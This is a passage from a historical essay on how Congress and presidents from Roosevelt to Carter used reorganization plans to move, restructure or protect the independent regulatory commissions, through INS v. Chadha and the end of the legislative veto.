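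The Brownlow Committee had tried to avoid the comparison with Europe. The legal historian Noah Rosenblum argues in *Making Presidential Democracy* that the rise of fascism pushed the committee's members to justify a stronger president by appealing to the separation of powers, even though the Progressive reformers who had taught them saw that separation as the main obstacle to good government. That helps explain why the report presented presidential control of the commissions as a return to the original Constitution. In 1938 this argument persuaded few of the bill's opponents.

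The House voted 202 to 143 on March 31 to take up the bill, according to Voteview. House leaders then offered a concession on how Congress could stop a reorganization. Under the Senate's version, it could do so only by a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Representative Frank Kniffin of Ohio proposed using a concurrent resolution instead, which both houses pass by simple majority and do not send to the president. The House agreed, 151 to 113. Roosevelt accepted the change, although he had written days earlier that a concurrent resolution only expressed the opinion of Congress and that using one this way would be unconstitutional.

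Despite the concession, the House killed the bill on April 8, 1938, voting 204 to 196, by Voteview's count, to send it back to committee. If four members of the majority had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed. The bill would have left the commissions where they were, so the vote did not settle anything about them, and neither house ever voted on the plan to divide them.

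### The Reorganization Act of 1939

The next bill was much narrower. It left the audit system and the Civil Service Commission unchanged and created no new departments. Its sponsor in the House, Lindsay Warren of North Carolina, described it as reorganization by the president "under a review by Congress".

The remaining dispute was whether supporters would need votes to approve a plan or opponents would need votes to block it. The House rejected a proposal to require approval by both houses, 139 to 176. On March 8, 1939, according to Voteview, it also rejected a motion to require both houses to agree to every detail of a plan, 163 to 236. A proposal to let either house block a plan alone failed more narrowly, 193 to 209. The House then passed the bill, 246 to 153.

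Wheeler tried again in the Senate and won at first. Voteview lists the March 21 vote as 46 to 43, and Dearborn lists it as 45 to 44. The Senate reconsidered the next day and rejected the amendment 46 to 44. It then passed the bill 63 to 23, and Roosevelt signed the Reorganization Act of 1939 on April 3.

The act replaced executive orders with reorganization plans. The president had to find that a change would serve one of five purposes, such as cutting spending or removing overlap, and then send a numbered plan to both houses on the same day while they were in session. The plan took effect after 60 calendar days unless both houses passed a concurrent resolution against it. As in 1932, the count restarted if Congress adjourned before the 60 days ended. A plan could transfer functions, combine them, or abolish an agency that had no functions left. It could not create or abolish a department,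 give an agency a power that no law authorized, or keep an agency running past the date Congress had set for it to end.

This two-house legislative veto was harder to use than the one-house veto of 1932, but easier than passing a new law, which opponents had to do under the 1933 act. A president now needed only one house to support a plan or fail to act against it.

Congress added an expedited procedure so that a plan's supporters could not prevent a vote by delay. If a committee had not reported a resolution of disapproval within ten days, a member who favored the resolution could move to take it from the committee, and debate on that motion was limited to one hour. Debate on the resolution was limited to ten hours. Members could not amend the resolution or disapprove only part of a plan, so a popular change could help an unpopular one in the same plan take effect.

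The act also exempted 21 agencies from any reorganization plan, which protected the commissions more strongly than the veto did. The exemption covered each agency as a whole, its parts, its head and its functions, so the president could not, for example, leave the FTC in place and move its investigators to the Department of Justice. Besides the FTC, the exempt agencies included the SEC, the FCC, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Federal Power Commission, the National Labor Relations Board, the Maritime Commission, the Tariff Commission and the Federal Reserve Board. They also included the Coast Guard, the Army engineers and the Veterans' Administration, which were not independent commissions.

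Congress assembled this list by bargaining. *Agencies Proposed to be Exempted under Reorganization Act of 1939*, a memo that Dreibelbis and Hooff (1941) wrote for the Federal Reserve's chairman, traces how each agency got on or off the list. The House bill first listed 16 agencies. On the floor, members added three bodies that dealt with railroad labor and pensions, and removed the National Bituminous Coal Commission, which regulated coal prices. The Senate added the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Mississippi River Commission. Both houses refused to add the Civil Aeronautics Authority, which Congress had created the year before to regulate airlines. A House member also tried and failed to remove the Labor Board.

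### What Congress rejected and what it accepted

Dearborn argues that Congress rejected the unitary executive theory but cautiously accepted the claim that the president, as the only official with a national electorate, can see the interest of the whole country when members of Congress cannot. The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, and Brownlow's group used it to justify absorbing the commissions and taking over the audit. The second claim supported giving the president the first move in reorganization.

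The outcome fits this reading well. The commissions and the Comptroller General kept their positions, while the president gained the power to write plans that became law unless Congress objected. The debates also support it, because Byrnes and others argued openly that a president chosen by the whole country could do what Congress had failed to do, and the majority voted down every attempt to require Congress to approve plans in advance. Dearborn claims only that this idea shaped the law's design, not that it caused the law to pass.

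Roosevelt's own allies removed the plan for the commissions before it could reach a vote, so "rejected" is a strong word for what happened to it. They evidently thought it would lose, and Brownlow's performance at the hearings gave them good reason, but their decision to avoid a fight is weaker evidence of Congress's view of the Constitution than a vote would have been. The defeat of the 1938 bill is even weaker evidence, because that bill exempted the commissions and contained the presidential initiative that Congress accepted a year later. Dearborn also acknowledges that many other things helped to defeat the bill.

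The list of exempt agencies is also hard to explain by constitutional theory. A wish to keep regulation away from the president doesn't explain why members left out the coal commission and the airline regulator, or why they included the Coast Guard. Friends in Congress probably mattered as much as principle. During the debate, Representative Jed Johnson of Oklahoma complained that the agencies had "too many friends in and out of Congress" for Congress to reorganize them itself. Those friends could also get an agency exempted.

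Congress did accept some presidential control over the commissions. Title II of the act added "any independent regulatory commission or board" to the agencies whose spending requests went through the president's budget office under the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. The act therefore stopped Roosevelt from moving the FTC but confirmed his control over the FTC's budget requests, so Dearborn's reading holds for the commissions' structure but not for their funding.

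Congress was cautious about presidential initiative as well. Wheeler's amendment, which would have ended that initiative, failed by two votes. The act required the president to send any plan to Congress before January 21, 1941, so the power lasted less than two years.

Rosenblum argues that the committee's vision largely came true over the next fifty years, even though its bill failed. The 1939 act suggests that this was not true for the commissions. Okayama concludes that they had become a permanent part of the government, since even a popular president backed by the leading experts in public administration could not abolish them.

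Independent commissions were permanent as a type, but the 1939 act did not make any particular commission permanent. Like the 1933 act, it applied to agencies "in the executive branch", yet Congress thought it necessary to exempt the FTC by name, which implies that the law would otherwise have covered it despite *Humphrey's Executor*. On that reading, only the votes of both houses could protect a commission that the act did not exempt from a reorganization plan.

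## 1939–1961: What reorganization plans did to commissions

The Reorganization Act of 1939 did not exempt the National Bituminous Coal Commission or the Civil Aeronautics Authority, and by April 1940 Roosevelt had sent Congress plans to move both into departments. The coal commission lost all its power to a cabinet secretary, while the airline regulators could still make their own decisions.

### Two ways into a department

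Plan II of 1939 abolished the coal commission, along with the offices of its seven members, and gave its functions to the secretary of the interior. Roosevelt's executive order had treated the Shipping Board the same way in 1933. The interior secretary now controlled the minimum prices at which companies could sell coal, and the staff who worked out those prices reported to him. Congress let the plan take effect.

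The Civil Aeronautics Authority was more complicated because it regulated airlines and helped run the airways they used. Its five members awarded routes and wrote safety rules, an administrator ran the airways, and a separate Air Safety Board investigated accidents. Plan III of 1940 gave the administrator more of the operating work. Plan IV then moved the whole organization into the Department of Commerce and abolished the Air Safety Board. The five members took over its investigations and became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB).

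Within the Commerce Department, the administrator worked for the secretary, but under Plan IV the CAB wrote rules, decided cases and conducted investigations independently. The secretary handled the board's budget, accounts, staffing, purchasing and similar routine work. The Brownlow Committee would have let an independent section do little besides decide cases. Because the CAB could also investigate and make policy by rule, it depended much less than such a section would have on what the department chose to send it.

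Many members of Congress still objected to the move. According to Moe's *Reorganizing the Executive Branch in the 20th Century* (2002), the House voted 232 to 153 to disapprove Plan IV, but the Senate voted 46 to 34 against disapproval, so the plan took effect. The House vote alone would have blocked it under the one-house veto of 1932.

The CAB became a model for later proposals. In 1947 Senator Homer Capehart of Indiana introduced a bill for a department of transportation that would have contained the CAB, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the Maritime Commission. All three would have made rules and decided cases independently, while the secretary managed their budgets and staff. According to a history of such proposals published by the Eno Center for Transportation, all three commissions opposed the bill. The railroads also opposed it because they wanted the ICC to stay independent.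 Congress did not act on it.

### The acts of 1945 and 1949

Days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Congress replaced Roosevelt's expired reorganization power with a much broader one. The First War Powers Act let him rearrange any part of the government during the war except the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Transferred functions would return to their old agencies six months after the war ended.

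Truman wanted a permanent reorganization power with no exempt agencies. Congress gave him the Reorganization Act of 1945, which expired in the spring of 1948 and wholly or partly exempted 11 agencies, about half as many as in 1939. A plan could not take anything from certain commissions, including the ICC and the SEC, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Pre-1960s Attempts to Create a U.S. Department of Transportation* (2019).

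For independent agencies that were not on the list, Congress barred plans from putting any new limit on the independent judgment with which they carried out their quasi-judicial or quasi-legislative functions (roughly, deciding cases and writing rules). A president could still move such a commission into a department, as Roosevelt had moved the CAB, but could not let the secretary dictate its decisions. On its face, the clause would also have prevented a repeat of the coal commission's absorption, at least for its rules and decisions.

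The clause gave little protection to a board that mainly ran programs. The three-member Social Security Board was independent until Plan I of 1939 placed it in the new Federal Security Agency, under that agency's administrator. Truman's Plan 2 of 1946 abolished the board and gave its functions to the administrator. After seven years inside the agency, the board had few grounds for claiming that it needed to be separate.

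When the 1945 act expired, Truman again asked for permanent authority to reorganize every agency. The House passed a bill on February 7, 1949, the day it was introduced, by 358 votes to 9. The bill kept the two-house veto but exempted the ICC, the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the military. The military exemption was really meant to protect the Army Corps of Engineers, whose dams and harbor projects had strong support in Congress. The House rejected an amendment to exempt every other independent regulatory commission, and voted 149 to 58 against dropping the exemptions altogether.

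Senator John McClellan's committee instead removed every exemption and let either house block a plan alone, because its members thought that if they exempted one agency, many others would demand the same treatment. Moe cites the political scientist Arthur Maass, who found that supporters of the Army Corps of Engineers gave up its exemption only in return for the one-house veto. The Senate prevailed on this point in the final negotiations, and Truman signed the act on June 20, 1949. The commissions lost the protection they had held since 1939, largely as a side effect of the bargain over the Corps's exemption.

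| Act | Protection for commissions | How Congress could block a plan | Could a plan abolish functions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | Most regulatory commissions fully exempt | Both houses vote against it | No |
| 1945 | 11 agencies wholly or partly exempt; independent judgment protected at others | Both houses vote against it | Yes |
| 1949 | None | Either house votes against it, by a majority of its full membership | Yes |

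Under the Reorganization Act of 1949, a president could propose to end all the FTC's functions and abolish the commission. The act did not allow a plan to abolish a cabinet department, so the Department of Commerce had better protection than the FTC. To survive such a plan, a commission now needed enough votes in one house of Congress to reject it.

The one-house veto was harder to use than its name suggests because it required a majority of a house's authorized membership, which meant 49 of the 96 senators or 218 of the 435 representatives. An absent senator therefore helped the president as much as one who voted for the plan. Congress later dropped this requirement. The 232 representatives who opposed Plan IV in 1940 would have been enough to defeat it under either version of the one-house veto.

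The act also made it difficult to create a well-insulated board by plan. A plan could set up a new commission, but its members' terms could not exceed four years, compared with seven at the FTC. As in 1939, a plan could not give an agency a new function. A president therefore still needed Congress to create regulatory powers or provide longer terms.

### The Maritime Commission goes in and comes out

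Congress had created the Maritime Commission in 1936 to regulate shipping lines, pay them subsidies and develop the merchant fleet. In a January 1946 memo, Ernest Williams, an analyst in the president's budget office, argued that an agency that promotes an industry comes to think like the businesses it helps, and cannot regulate them or its own programs well. He proposed a Federal Transportation Agency for the promotional work and, eventually, a single separate commission to regulate all forms of transportation.

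The budget office agreed with him only in part. Its draft plan of May 1946 would have put the CAB and the Maritime Commission in the new agency but kept the CAB independent. The staff could not agree on how to divide the maritime work, so they left the section on the commission's functions blank. Truman never submitted the plan. The Eno Center for Transportation found no full explanation in the budget office's files but considers the maritime problem the most likely reason.

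Truman's Reorganization Plan 6 of 1949 gave the chair of the U.S. Maritime Commission executive authority over its operations, and nobody in Congress introduced a resolution against it. His Plan 21 of 1950 abolished the commission and divided its work between two bodies in the Department of Commerce. A three-member Federal Maritime Board regulated carriers and awarded subsidies, and a Maritime Administration did everything else.

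The board regulated independently of the secretary. Truman's Plan 5 of 1950 gave the secretary almost all the functions of other officials in the department, but according to the U.S. Code (1950), Plan 21 exempted the board. Without that exemption, the secretary might have acquired the board's powers. However, the board's chair, one of its three members, also headed the Maritime Administration and took orders from the secretary in that job.

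At the Senate hearings in May 1950, the main dispute was about subsidies. Under the plan, the board's subsidy decisions were to be "guided by" the general policies of the secretary of commerce. The secretary, Charles Sawyer, testified that the board did not have to follow these policies, because the plan did not make its decisions "subject to" them. That reading supports the board's independence, but a later secretary could have read the same words differently.

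Senator Ralph Brewster of Maine, who led the opposition, argued that the regulators would lose their prestige and their direct access to the president. He also read out a letter in which the commission's chair, Philip Fleming, and three colleagues had called the distinction between regulating and promoting shipping "unrealistic and impractical". Fleming now testified for the plan. On the day it took effect, Truman nominated him for a new post as under secretary of commerce for transportation.

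Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington defended the plan by saying that the commission's five members had feuded so badly that at times they could not hold a meeting. The Senate rejected Brewster's resolution, 14 to 59. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that shipping, railroad and freight groups had opposed the plan at the hearings. But this was not enough to save a commission that few senators respected.

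President Kennedy's Plan 7 of 1961 moved maritime regulation out of the Commerce Department. It abolished the Federal Maritime Board, gave the board's regulatory work to a new five-member Federal Maritime Commission outside any department, and gave its subsidy work to the secretary of commerce. This division was much closer to Williams's proposal of 1946. The plan also shows that a president can use a reorganization plan to make regulators more independent, although the 1949 act barred Kennedy from giving the commissioners terms longer than four years.

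### Control through the chair

Most of the other plans for commissions left them where they were and changed who ran them. The idea came from the first Hoover Commission, formally the Commission on Organization of the Executive Branch, which Congress created in 1947. Its members, drawn equally from both parties, chose Herbert Hoover as their chair.

The Hoover Commission mostly shared the Brownlow Committee's belief in clear lines of authority under the president, but it did not want to break up the regulatory commissions. In *An Appraisal of the Hoover Commission Approach To Administrative Reorganization*, the political scientist Durham (1949) wrote that the Hoover Commission would accept the "headless fourth branch" if each chair managed the agency's administration. He thought the regulatory commissions' small size helped explain this tolerance. Nine of them employed about 12,000 people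 and cost $57 million a year, out of a federal budget of more than $40 billion.

The Hoover Commission reasoned that a group of equals is good at deliberating but bad at managing an office. Members of independent commissions had to agree on hiring, assignments and spending, which was slow and took time from their cases. The Hoover Commission therefore recommended giving all administrative responsibility to the chair.

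On March 13, 1950, Truman sent Congress seven plans based on this advice, numbered 7 to 13. They covered the ICC, the FTC, the Federal Power Commission, the SEC, the FCC, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) and the CAB. In an accompanying message, Truman (1950) noted that even the smallest of these agencies had more than 600 employees and the largest more than 2,000.

The plan for the FTC, which gave the chair control of staff, work and spending, is typical. Under *Reorganization Plan No. 8 of 1950*, the other members kept four protections:

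- The chair had to follow the commission's general policies and its regulatory decisions.
- The commission had to approve the chair's choices to head its main divisions.
- Each member kept control of the staff in his own office.
- The commission as a whole could revise the budget request and divide the money among major programs.

Truman's plans also let the president choose the chair at the FTC, the ICC, the Federal Power Commission and the SEC. The president already had this power at the other three agencies.

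Truman insisted that the plans would not affect the commissions' independence as regulators. The plans did not change the voting, so an FTC chair still had one vote out of five and could not issue an order alone. But commissioners vote on what their staff bring them, and the chair could influence that through staff assignments. For example, a chair who wanted to stop an investigation into cigarette advertising that three colleagues supported could not overrule them, but could assign the best lawyers elsewhere and leave two inexperienced ones on the case. The other members could respond by adopting a general policy or moving money between programs, though both are clumsy ways to manage one investigation.

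The president's power to choose the chair made this control more valuable. *Humphrey's Executor* protected a commissioner's seat but not the job of running the agency. A chair whom the president could replace at will risked losing the staff, the budget and most of the position's influence while remaining a commissioner. A president in 1950 could therefore put pressure on a chair without finding neglect or malfeasance.

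A plan could go even further and transfer a board's entire function to its chair. Truman's Plan 25 of 1950, described in his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 25 of 1950*, did this to the National Security Resources Board and left the board to give advice. That board advised the president on mobilizing for war and was not an independent regulator. But the 1949 act did not limit this method to advisory bodies, and a president could have proposed the same for the FTC.

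Plan 12, for the NLRB, went beyond management. It would have abolished the office of the agency's independent general counsel and returned its powers to the board. In 1947 Congress had given the general counsel most of the power to start cases and left the board to judge them. This was one way to separate prosecutors from judges without putting either under a cabinet secretary.

### The Landis report and Kennedy's plans

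In 1960, President-elect Kennedy asked James Landis, who had served on the FTC and chaired both the SEC and the CAB, to study the commissions. Landis's *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (1960) found them overwhelmed by their cases. The CAB took an average of 32 months to finish formal proceedings. The Federal Power Commission estimated that it needed 13 years to clear its 2,313 pending cases on natural gas prices, and that even with three times the staff it would not catch up with new cases until 2043.

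Landis thought the label "independent" hid how much the commissions already relied on the president. He identified four formal ties: the president appointed the members, controlled the budget requests, cleared the commissions' proposals for new laws and, except at the ICC, chose the chair. The budget may have mattered most. In fiscal 1950 the SEC had 1,060 authorized employees and received 496 registration statements from companies that wanted to sell securities. In 1955 it had 699 employees for 849 statements. The cuts show how much damage a president could do without a reorganization plan, although Landis blamed Congress and the commissions' own leaders as well as the budget office.

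White House staff also intervened informally. Landis cited Sherman Adams, President Eisenhower's chief aide, who had interfered in a CAB case about an airline. The CAB was in the Department of Commerce for most of Eisenhower's presidency, but this pressure came from the White House, not the secretary, so a commission outside the department would have been just as exposed to it.

He proposed small White House offices to coordinate policy on transportation, communications and energy, and another to oversee the regulatory agencies, but he did not recommend moving the commissions into departments. A department of transportation might eventually make sense, he wrote, but nobody yet knew enough about coordinating these agencies to design one. He thought the president should make sure that a commission did its job but stay out of its individual cases, just as with a court. He wanted an executive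 order to forbid private approaches to commissioners about pending cases, including approaches from the new offices.

Landis also wanted stronger chairs than Truman had proposed. The chairs would prepare the budget request and divide the money among programs, powers that the 1950 plans had left to all the members. The members would still confirm division heads, and each member could choose up to three assistants.

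To reduce delay, he proposed that commissions let a single member, a small panel or a group of staff decide cases. The losing side could ask the full commission to review the decision, but the commission could refuse. This would save commissioners much time and give more influence to whoever chose the people deciding cases.

Landis advised Kennedy to ask for a return to the two-house veto. Congress renewed the reorganization power in 1961 but kept the one-house veto. Kennedy then sent Congress five plans for delegating work. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *Reorganization plans of 1961* (1961) lists them as covering the SEC, the FCC, the CAB, the FTC and the NLRB. At the first four, the members would decide which functions to delegate, but the chair would choose the commissioners or staff to perform them.

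### Which plans survived

The table lists the main plans that affected commissions between 1939 and 1961. In each vote, the first number is for blocking the plan.

| Plan | What it would do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| II of 1939 | Abolish the coal commission and give its functions to the secretary of the interior | Took effect |
| III and IV of 1940 | Move the airline regulators into Commerce, with an independent CAB | Took effect; on Plan IV, House 232–153, Senate 34–46 |
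| 2 of 1946 | Abolish the Social Security Board and give its functions to an administrator | Took effect |
| 6 of 1949 | Strengthen the Maritime Commission's chair | Took effect unopposed |
| 7 of 1950 | Strengthen the ICC's chair and let the president choose the chair | Blocked by the Senate |
| 8 of 1950 | The same for the FTC | Took effect |
| 9 of 1950 | The same for the Federal Power Commission | Took effect |
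| 10 of 1950 | The same for the SEC | Took effect |
| 11 of 1950 | Strengthen the FCC's chair | Blocked by the Senate |
| 12 of 1950 | Strengthen the NLRB's chair and abolish its general counsel | Blocked by the Senate |
| 13 of 1950 | Strengthen the CAB's chair | Took effect |
| 21 of 1950 | Replace the Maritime Commission with a board and an administration in Commerce | Took effect; Senate 14–59 |
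| 1 of 1961 | Let the SEC delegate cases, with the chair assigning them | Blocked by the Senate |
| 2 of 1961 | The same for the FCC | Blocked by the House |
| 3 of 1961 | The same for the CAB | Took effect |
| 4 of 1961 | The same for the FTC | Took effect; House 178–221 |
| 5 of 1961 | Let the NLRB delegate cases | Blocked by the House |
| 7 of 1961 | Create an independent Federal Maritime Commission | Took effect |

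Congress was more likely to block plans for commissions than other plans. In 1950, four of Truman's seven plans for stronger chairs took effect, compared with at least 16 of his other 20. The exact number is uncertain because Moe counts 22 successes among all 27 plans, while an earlier Congressional Research Service report counts 20. The Senate blocked the other three plans for stronger chairs, each with at least 49 votes, the number the 1949 act required.

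The ICC was the oldest of the regulatory commissions, and its members took turns as chair, so a chair chosen by the president would have been a larger change there than at the FCC or the CAB. The railroads had also told Congress in 1948 that they wanted the ICC to remain independent. Presidents could not choose its chair until another plan took effect in 1969. The problem with the NLRB plan was that it would have undone part of a law Congress had passed only three years before, after a bitter fight over labor unions.

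In 1961 the House rejected the FCC plan by a wide margin, partly because it would have strengthened the commission's chair, Newton Minow. He had just harshly criticized the quality of television in a speech to the broadcasters' convention. The trade magazine Broadcasting reported that members of Congress saw the plan as a White House attempt to take their power over the commission, because the chair served at the president's pleasure. One critic it quoted feared that the other six commissioners would become little more than "scribes".

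But the FTC plan gave its chair much the same power to assign work, and the House voted against blocking it that same month, 178 to 221 according to Voteview. The difference probably had more to do with the companies affected than with the text of the plans. Broadcasters needed FCC licenses to stay in business and followed the agency closely, while the FTC dealt with thousands of firms in unrelated industries, and few of those firms had reason to care about its internal management.

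The Senate blocked the SEC plan on June 21, 1961, with opposition from both parties. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, a Democrat like Kennedy, accepted in the Congressional Record that delays at the commissions were a real problem, but he opposed the plan for reasons he expected to differ from the Republican leader's. Congress soon passed ordinary statutes giving both the FCC and the SEC power to delegate. This suggests that many members objected less to delegation than to the way the plans arranged it, which they could not change because they had to accept or reject each plan whole.

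If Congress had given Kennedy the two-house veto that Landis wanted, each of the three defeated plans would have taken effect unless the other house had also rejected it. The one-house veto protected commissions that had enough attentive supporters, but the Maritime Commission had too few for it to help.

### Location and control

By the summer of 1950, the Civil Aeronautics Board was inside the Department of Commerce, while the Federal Trade Commission was outside every department. A company with a case before either agency would have noticed little difference. The president chose both chairs, the chairs managed the staff in almost the same way, and no cabinet secretary could tell the members of either agency how to decide cases.

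Reorganization plans under the same act moved both the coal commission and the CAB into departments. The secretary of the interior received the coal commission's functions, but the secretary of commerce took over only the CAB's paperwork. A commission's location is therefore a poor guide to its independence unless one also knows who may exercise its functions, who controls its staff and money, and who can replace its chair. Congress often fought hardest over location, perhaps because a move to a department is easier to see than a transfer of power to the chair.

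A commission's location still affected how secure its independence was. The Federal Maritime Board needed an explicit exemption to keep its functions from passing to the secretary of commerce, and the Social Security Board survived for only seven years inside a larger agency. A commission in a department could be independent, but its independence depended on a few sentences in a plan, which a later president could try to remove with another plan. The FTC lost independence more slowly. Its members kept their seats, votes and separate building, but the chair chosen by the president gained more control over the work that reached them.

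## 1971–1984: A ban on abolishing commissions by plan, and the end of the plan power

Kennedy's plans of 1961 left the commissions as small groups whose members voted on decisions. Ten years later, a six-member council advising President Nixon proposed replacing most of these groups with single officials. The President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization was usually called the Ash Council, after its chair, the businessman Roy Ash. It studied seven commissions: the Civil Aeronautics Board, the FTC, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the SEC, the Federal Maritime Commission, the FCC and the Federal Power Commission (Breyer, 1971).

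### The Ash Council

The council wanted a single administrator, responsible to the president, to run each agency that regulated transportation, power, securities or consumer protection. Of the seven commissions, only the FCC worked outside these fields. In the White House's *Statement on Releasing a Report on Selected Independent Regulatory Agencies* (1971), Nixon summarized the criticisms the council found convincing. These were that the commissions answered directly to nobody, adapted slowly and did not coordinate their work with each other or with national policy, and that deciding as a group was inefficient and let members avoid responsibility.

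The Brownlow Committee had made similar complaints in 1937, but it wanted independent officials to keep deciding cases. The Ash Council proposed giving that job to the administrator, who would have 30 days to review a hearing examiner's decision, mainly to check that it fitted the agency's policy. In transportation, power and securities, the losing side could then appeal to a new specialized court.

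Nixon did not commit himself to the proposal and invited comments until April 20. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, opposed it as a general reform. ACUS saw no persuasive evidence that commissions produced weaker or less coordinated policies than agencies with a single head. Both kinds of agency had the same faults, which ACUS blamed partly on the difficulty of the work and on statutes without clear goals for regulators. It called the idea that a single administrator would solve these problems "simplistic, unsupported by empirical data". It also thought that groups had more varied experience and made more moderate policies, and that a single official who both prosecuted and judged companies would look less fair than a commission. ACUS accepted that a single administrator might work better where Congress wanted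 a sharp change in regulation.

Richard Smith, an SEC commissioner, found much of the proposal appealing even though it would have eliminated his job. In a panel discussion, he pointed out that the SEC's chair already controlled the staff and held the chair only as long as the president wished (Smith, 1971, *Transcript of Remarks of Richard B. Smith*). He was more worried about the SEC's power to write rules. Congress had told the commission to act in the public interest and largely left it to decide what that meant, and Smith was not comfortable giving one person so much discretion. He had noticed that he became more cautious under an activist chair and less cautious under a passive one, which he thought was good for the commission. He preferred a commission of three members, which would be faster than one of five and still give both parties seats. He also doubted that Congress would accept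 a single administrator.

Congress never adopted the proposal. The Reorganization Act of 1949 exempted no commissions, so Nixon could have tried to replace one by plan until his authority expired in April 1973, but he never did. A majority in either house could have blocked such a plan, and the House and Senate had already used that power against much smaller changes at the SEC and the FCC in 1961.

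### The ban of 1977

President Ford never had reorganization authority. President Carter asked for it soon after taking office, and Congress granted it for three years in the Reorganization Act of 1977, which Carter signed on April 6. The act kept the one-house veto but added a limit in section 905(a)(1). No plan could abolish an independent regulatory agency, transfer it or all its functions, or consolidate two or more such agencies or all their functions. The ban also covered any reorganization that had one of these effects, whatever the plan called it.

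This was narrower than the protection of 1939, when Congress had listed particular agencies and exempted everything they did. Under the 1977 act, a president could still propose to:

- move part of a commission, or some of its functions, to another agency;
- rearrange powers inside a commission;
- let an officer delegate functions;
- abolish a function, unless it was an enforcement function or a program created by statute.

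Carter could not have moved the FTC into the Department of Commerce, for example, or merged it with the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But he could have proposed giving the secretary of commerce all the FTC's consumer protection work and leaving the five commissioners with antitrust cases. Congress did not specify how much a commission had to keep. If a plan left a commission with a single minor duty, opponents could have argued that this had the effect of transferring everything, but the president could have replied that the commission had not lost all its functions.

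The act also did not define "independent regulatory agency", and the ban did not protect every commission. Carter's Plan 2 of 1978 broke up the Civil Service Commission and gave most of its management work to a single director, similar to what Senator Byrnes had proposed in 1937. The commission had several members and stood outside the departments, but it managed the government's own workforce instead of regulating an industry, and Congress let the plan take effect.

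Congress added the new limits partly because of doubts that the one-house veto was constitutional. Members had argued for years that it was not, and in 1977 the House Committee on Government Operations admitted that the courts might agree. According to the Second Circuit in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. CBS, Inc.* (1984), the committee hoped that a new voting procedure and "added limitations" on the president's power had reduced this risk. Protecting major commissions from the president's plans narrowed the power, which made it easier to defend in court.

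The Congressional Research Service gives a more political explanation for the limits Congress added from the 1950s onward, tracing each to something a majority regarded as an abuse by the White House. That explanation fits the ban less well, because Nixon had never sent Congress a plan to carry out the Ash Council's advice. But members had at least seen from the council's report what a president might try.

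### Two ways to change an energy regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and has five members. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a commission appointed by Carter recommended replacing the NRC's members with a single administrator in the executive branch. The 1977 act would have made this hard to do by plan, and Carter chose to keep the NRC and strengthen its chair.

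His Plan 1 of 1980 left the commissioners in charge of setting policy, making rules and deciding cases. It made the chair, whom the president chooses, the agency's chief executive and spokesperson, and required the head of the staff to report to the chair. The plan also transferred to the chair the commission's powers in an emergency at a particular plant, so the chair could issue orders during an accident without waiting for the other commissioners to vote.

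This went further than Truman's plans of 1950, under which a chair could not issue orders alone, but it was lawful under the 1977 act because the powers stayed inside the NRC. Letting one person act during a reactor accident makes sense, since five people may take too long to agree. But it also gives the most urgent decisions to the member most dependent on the president.

Congress had made a much larger change to another energy regulator by ordinary statute in August 1977, when it created the Department of Energy, abolished the Federal Power Commission, and divided the commission's work between the secretary of energy and a new Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Carter could not have done this by plan, because the Reorganization Act of 1977 barred plans from creating a department or abolishing a regulatory commission.

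FERC is inside the department, but the secretary cannot supervise its five members or their staff. The secretary may propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision, but the members decide whether to adopt the rule. Congress therefore went against the Ash Council's advice on power regulation and gave FERC a position close to that of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) inside the Department of Commerce in 1940.

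FERC's protection was firmer than the CAB's because it came from a statute, not a reorganization plan. A sentence in the U.S. Code section headed *Reorganization* makes FERC an "independent regulatory agency" for the purposes of the rules on plans. Without it, a president could have argued that FERC was only part of the Department of Energy and that a plan could give its functions to the secretary.

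### *INS v. Chadha*

The one-house veto ended because of an immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya, stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. He conceded that the government could deport him, but asked it to suspend his deportation, as the law allowed in cases of hardship. An immigration judge granted the suspension under a power that Congress had given to the Attorney General, and the government reported the decision to Congress. The same law let either house cancel a suspension by passing a resolution.

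On December 12, 1975, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. The House passed it four days later. The resolution had not been printed, so members had little to go on except a statement by Eilberg. The immigration judge then ordered Chadha's deportation. When Chadha challenged the law in court, the Immigration and Naturalization Service agreed with him that it was unconstitutional, and lawyers for the House and Senate defended it.

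In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Chadha. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, first concluded that the House had exercised legislative power, because its vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the Attorney General. Without the veto clause, Congress would have had to pass a law to force the Attorney General to deport Chadha.

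The Constitution requires both houses to pass a bill (bicameralism) and Congress to present it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). Burger explained that bicameralism makes two separate bodies study a proposal, while presentment protects the executive branch from Congress and shields the public from unwise laws. The House resolution met neither requirement. Burger was willing to assume that the legislative veto was useful, but he wrote that it still had to comply with the Constitution.

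Justice Powell agreed with the result for the narrower reason that the House had acted like a court when it decided that particular people should leave the country. Justice White dissented. He called the legislative veto an important political invention and noted that Congress had put it into nearly 200 statutes.

Burger's reasoning applied easily to the reorganization acts. When one house voted against a plan, it stopped a change the president had made under a power granted by law, just as the House had overruled the Attorney General. The two-house veto of 1939 was also defective because Congress did not present its resolution to the president. After *Chadha*, Congress could no longer let a plan take effect automatically while keeping a way to stop it that the president could not veto.

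Critics had made a second argument, which *Chadha* did not settle. A plan often changed who held a power under a statute, so the president was in effect amending laws that both houses had passed. The law professor Philip Kurland told a House subcommittee in 1977 that this reversed the Constitution's roles, with the president writing the law and Congress holding the veto. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, proposed that both houses approve each plan and send it to the president for signature. Carter's supporters wanted to keep the veto, and Brooks accepted a compromise. It required the chairs of the two responsible committees to introduce a resolution against every plan, and if a committee did not act on it within 45 days, any member could call for a vote.

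### The suits over the 1978 plan

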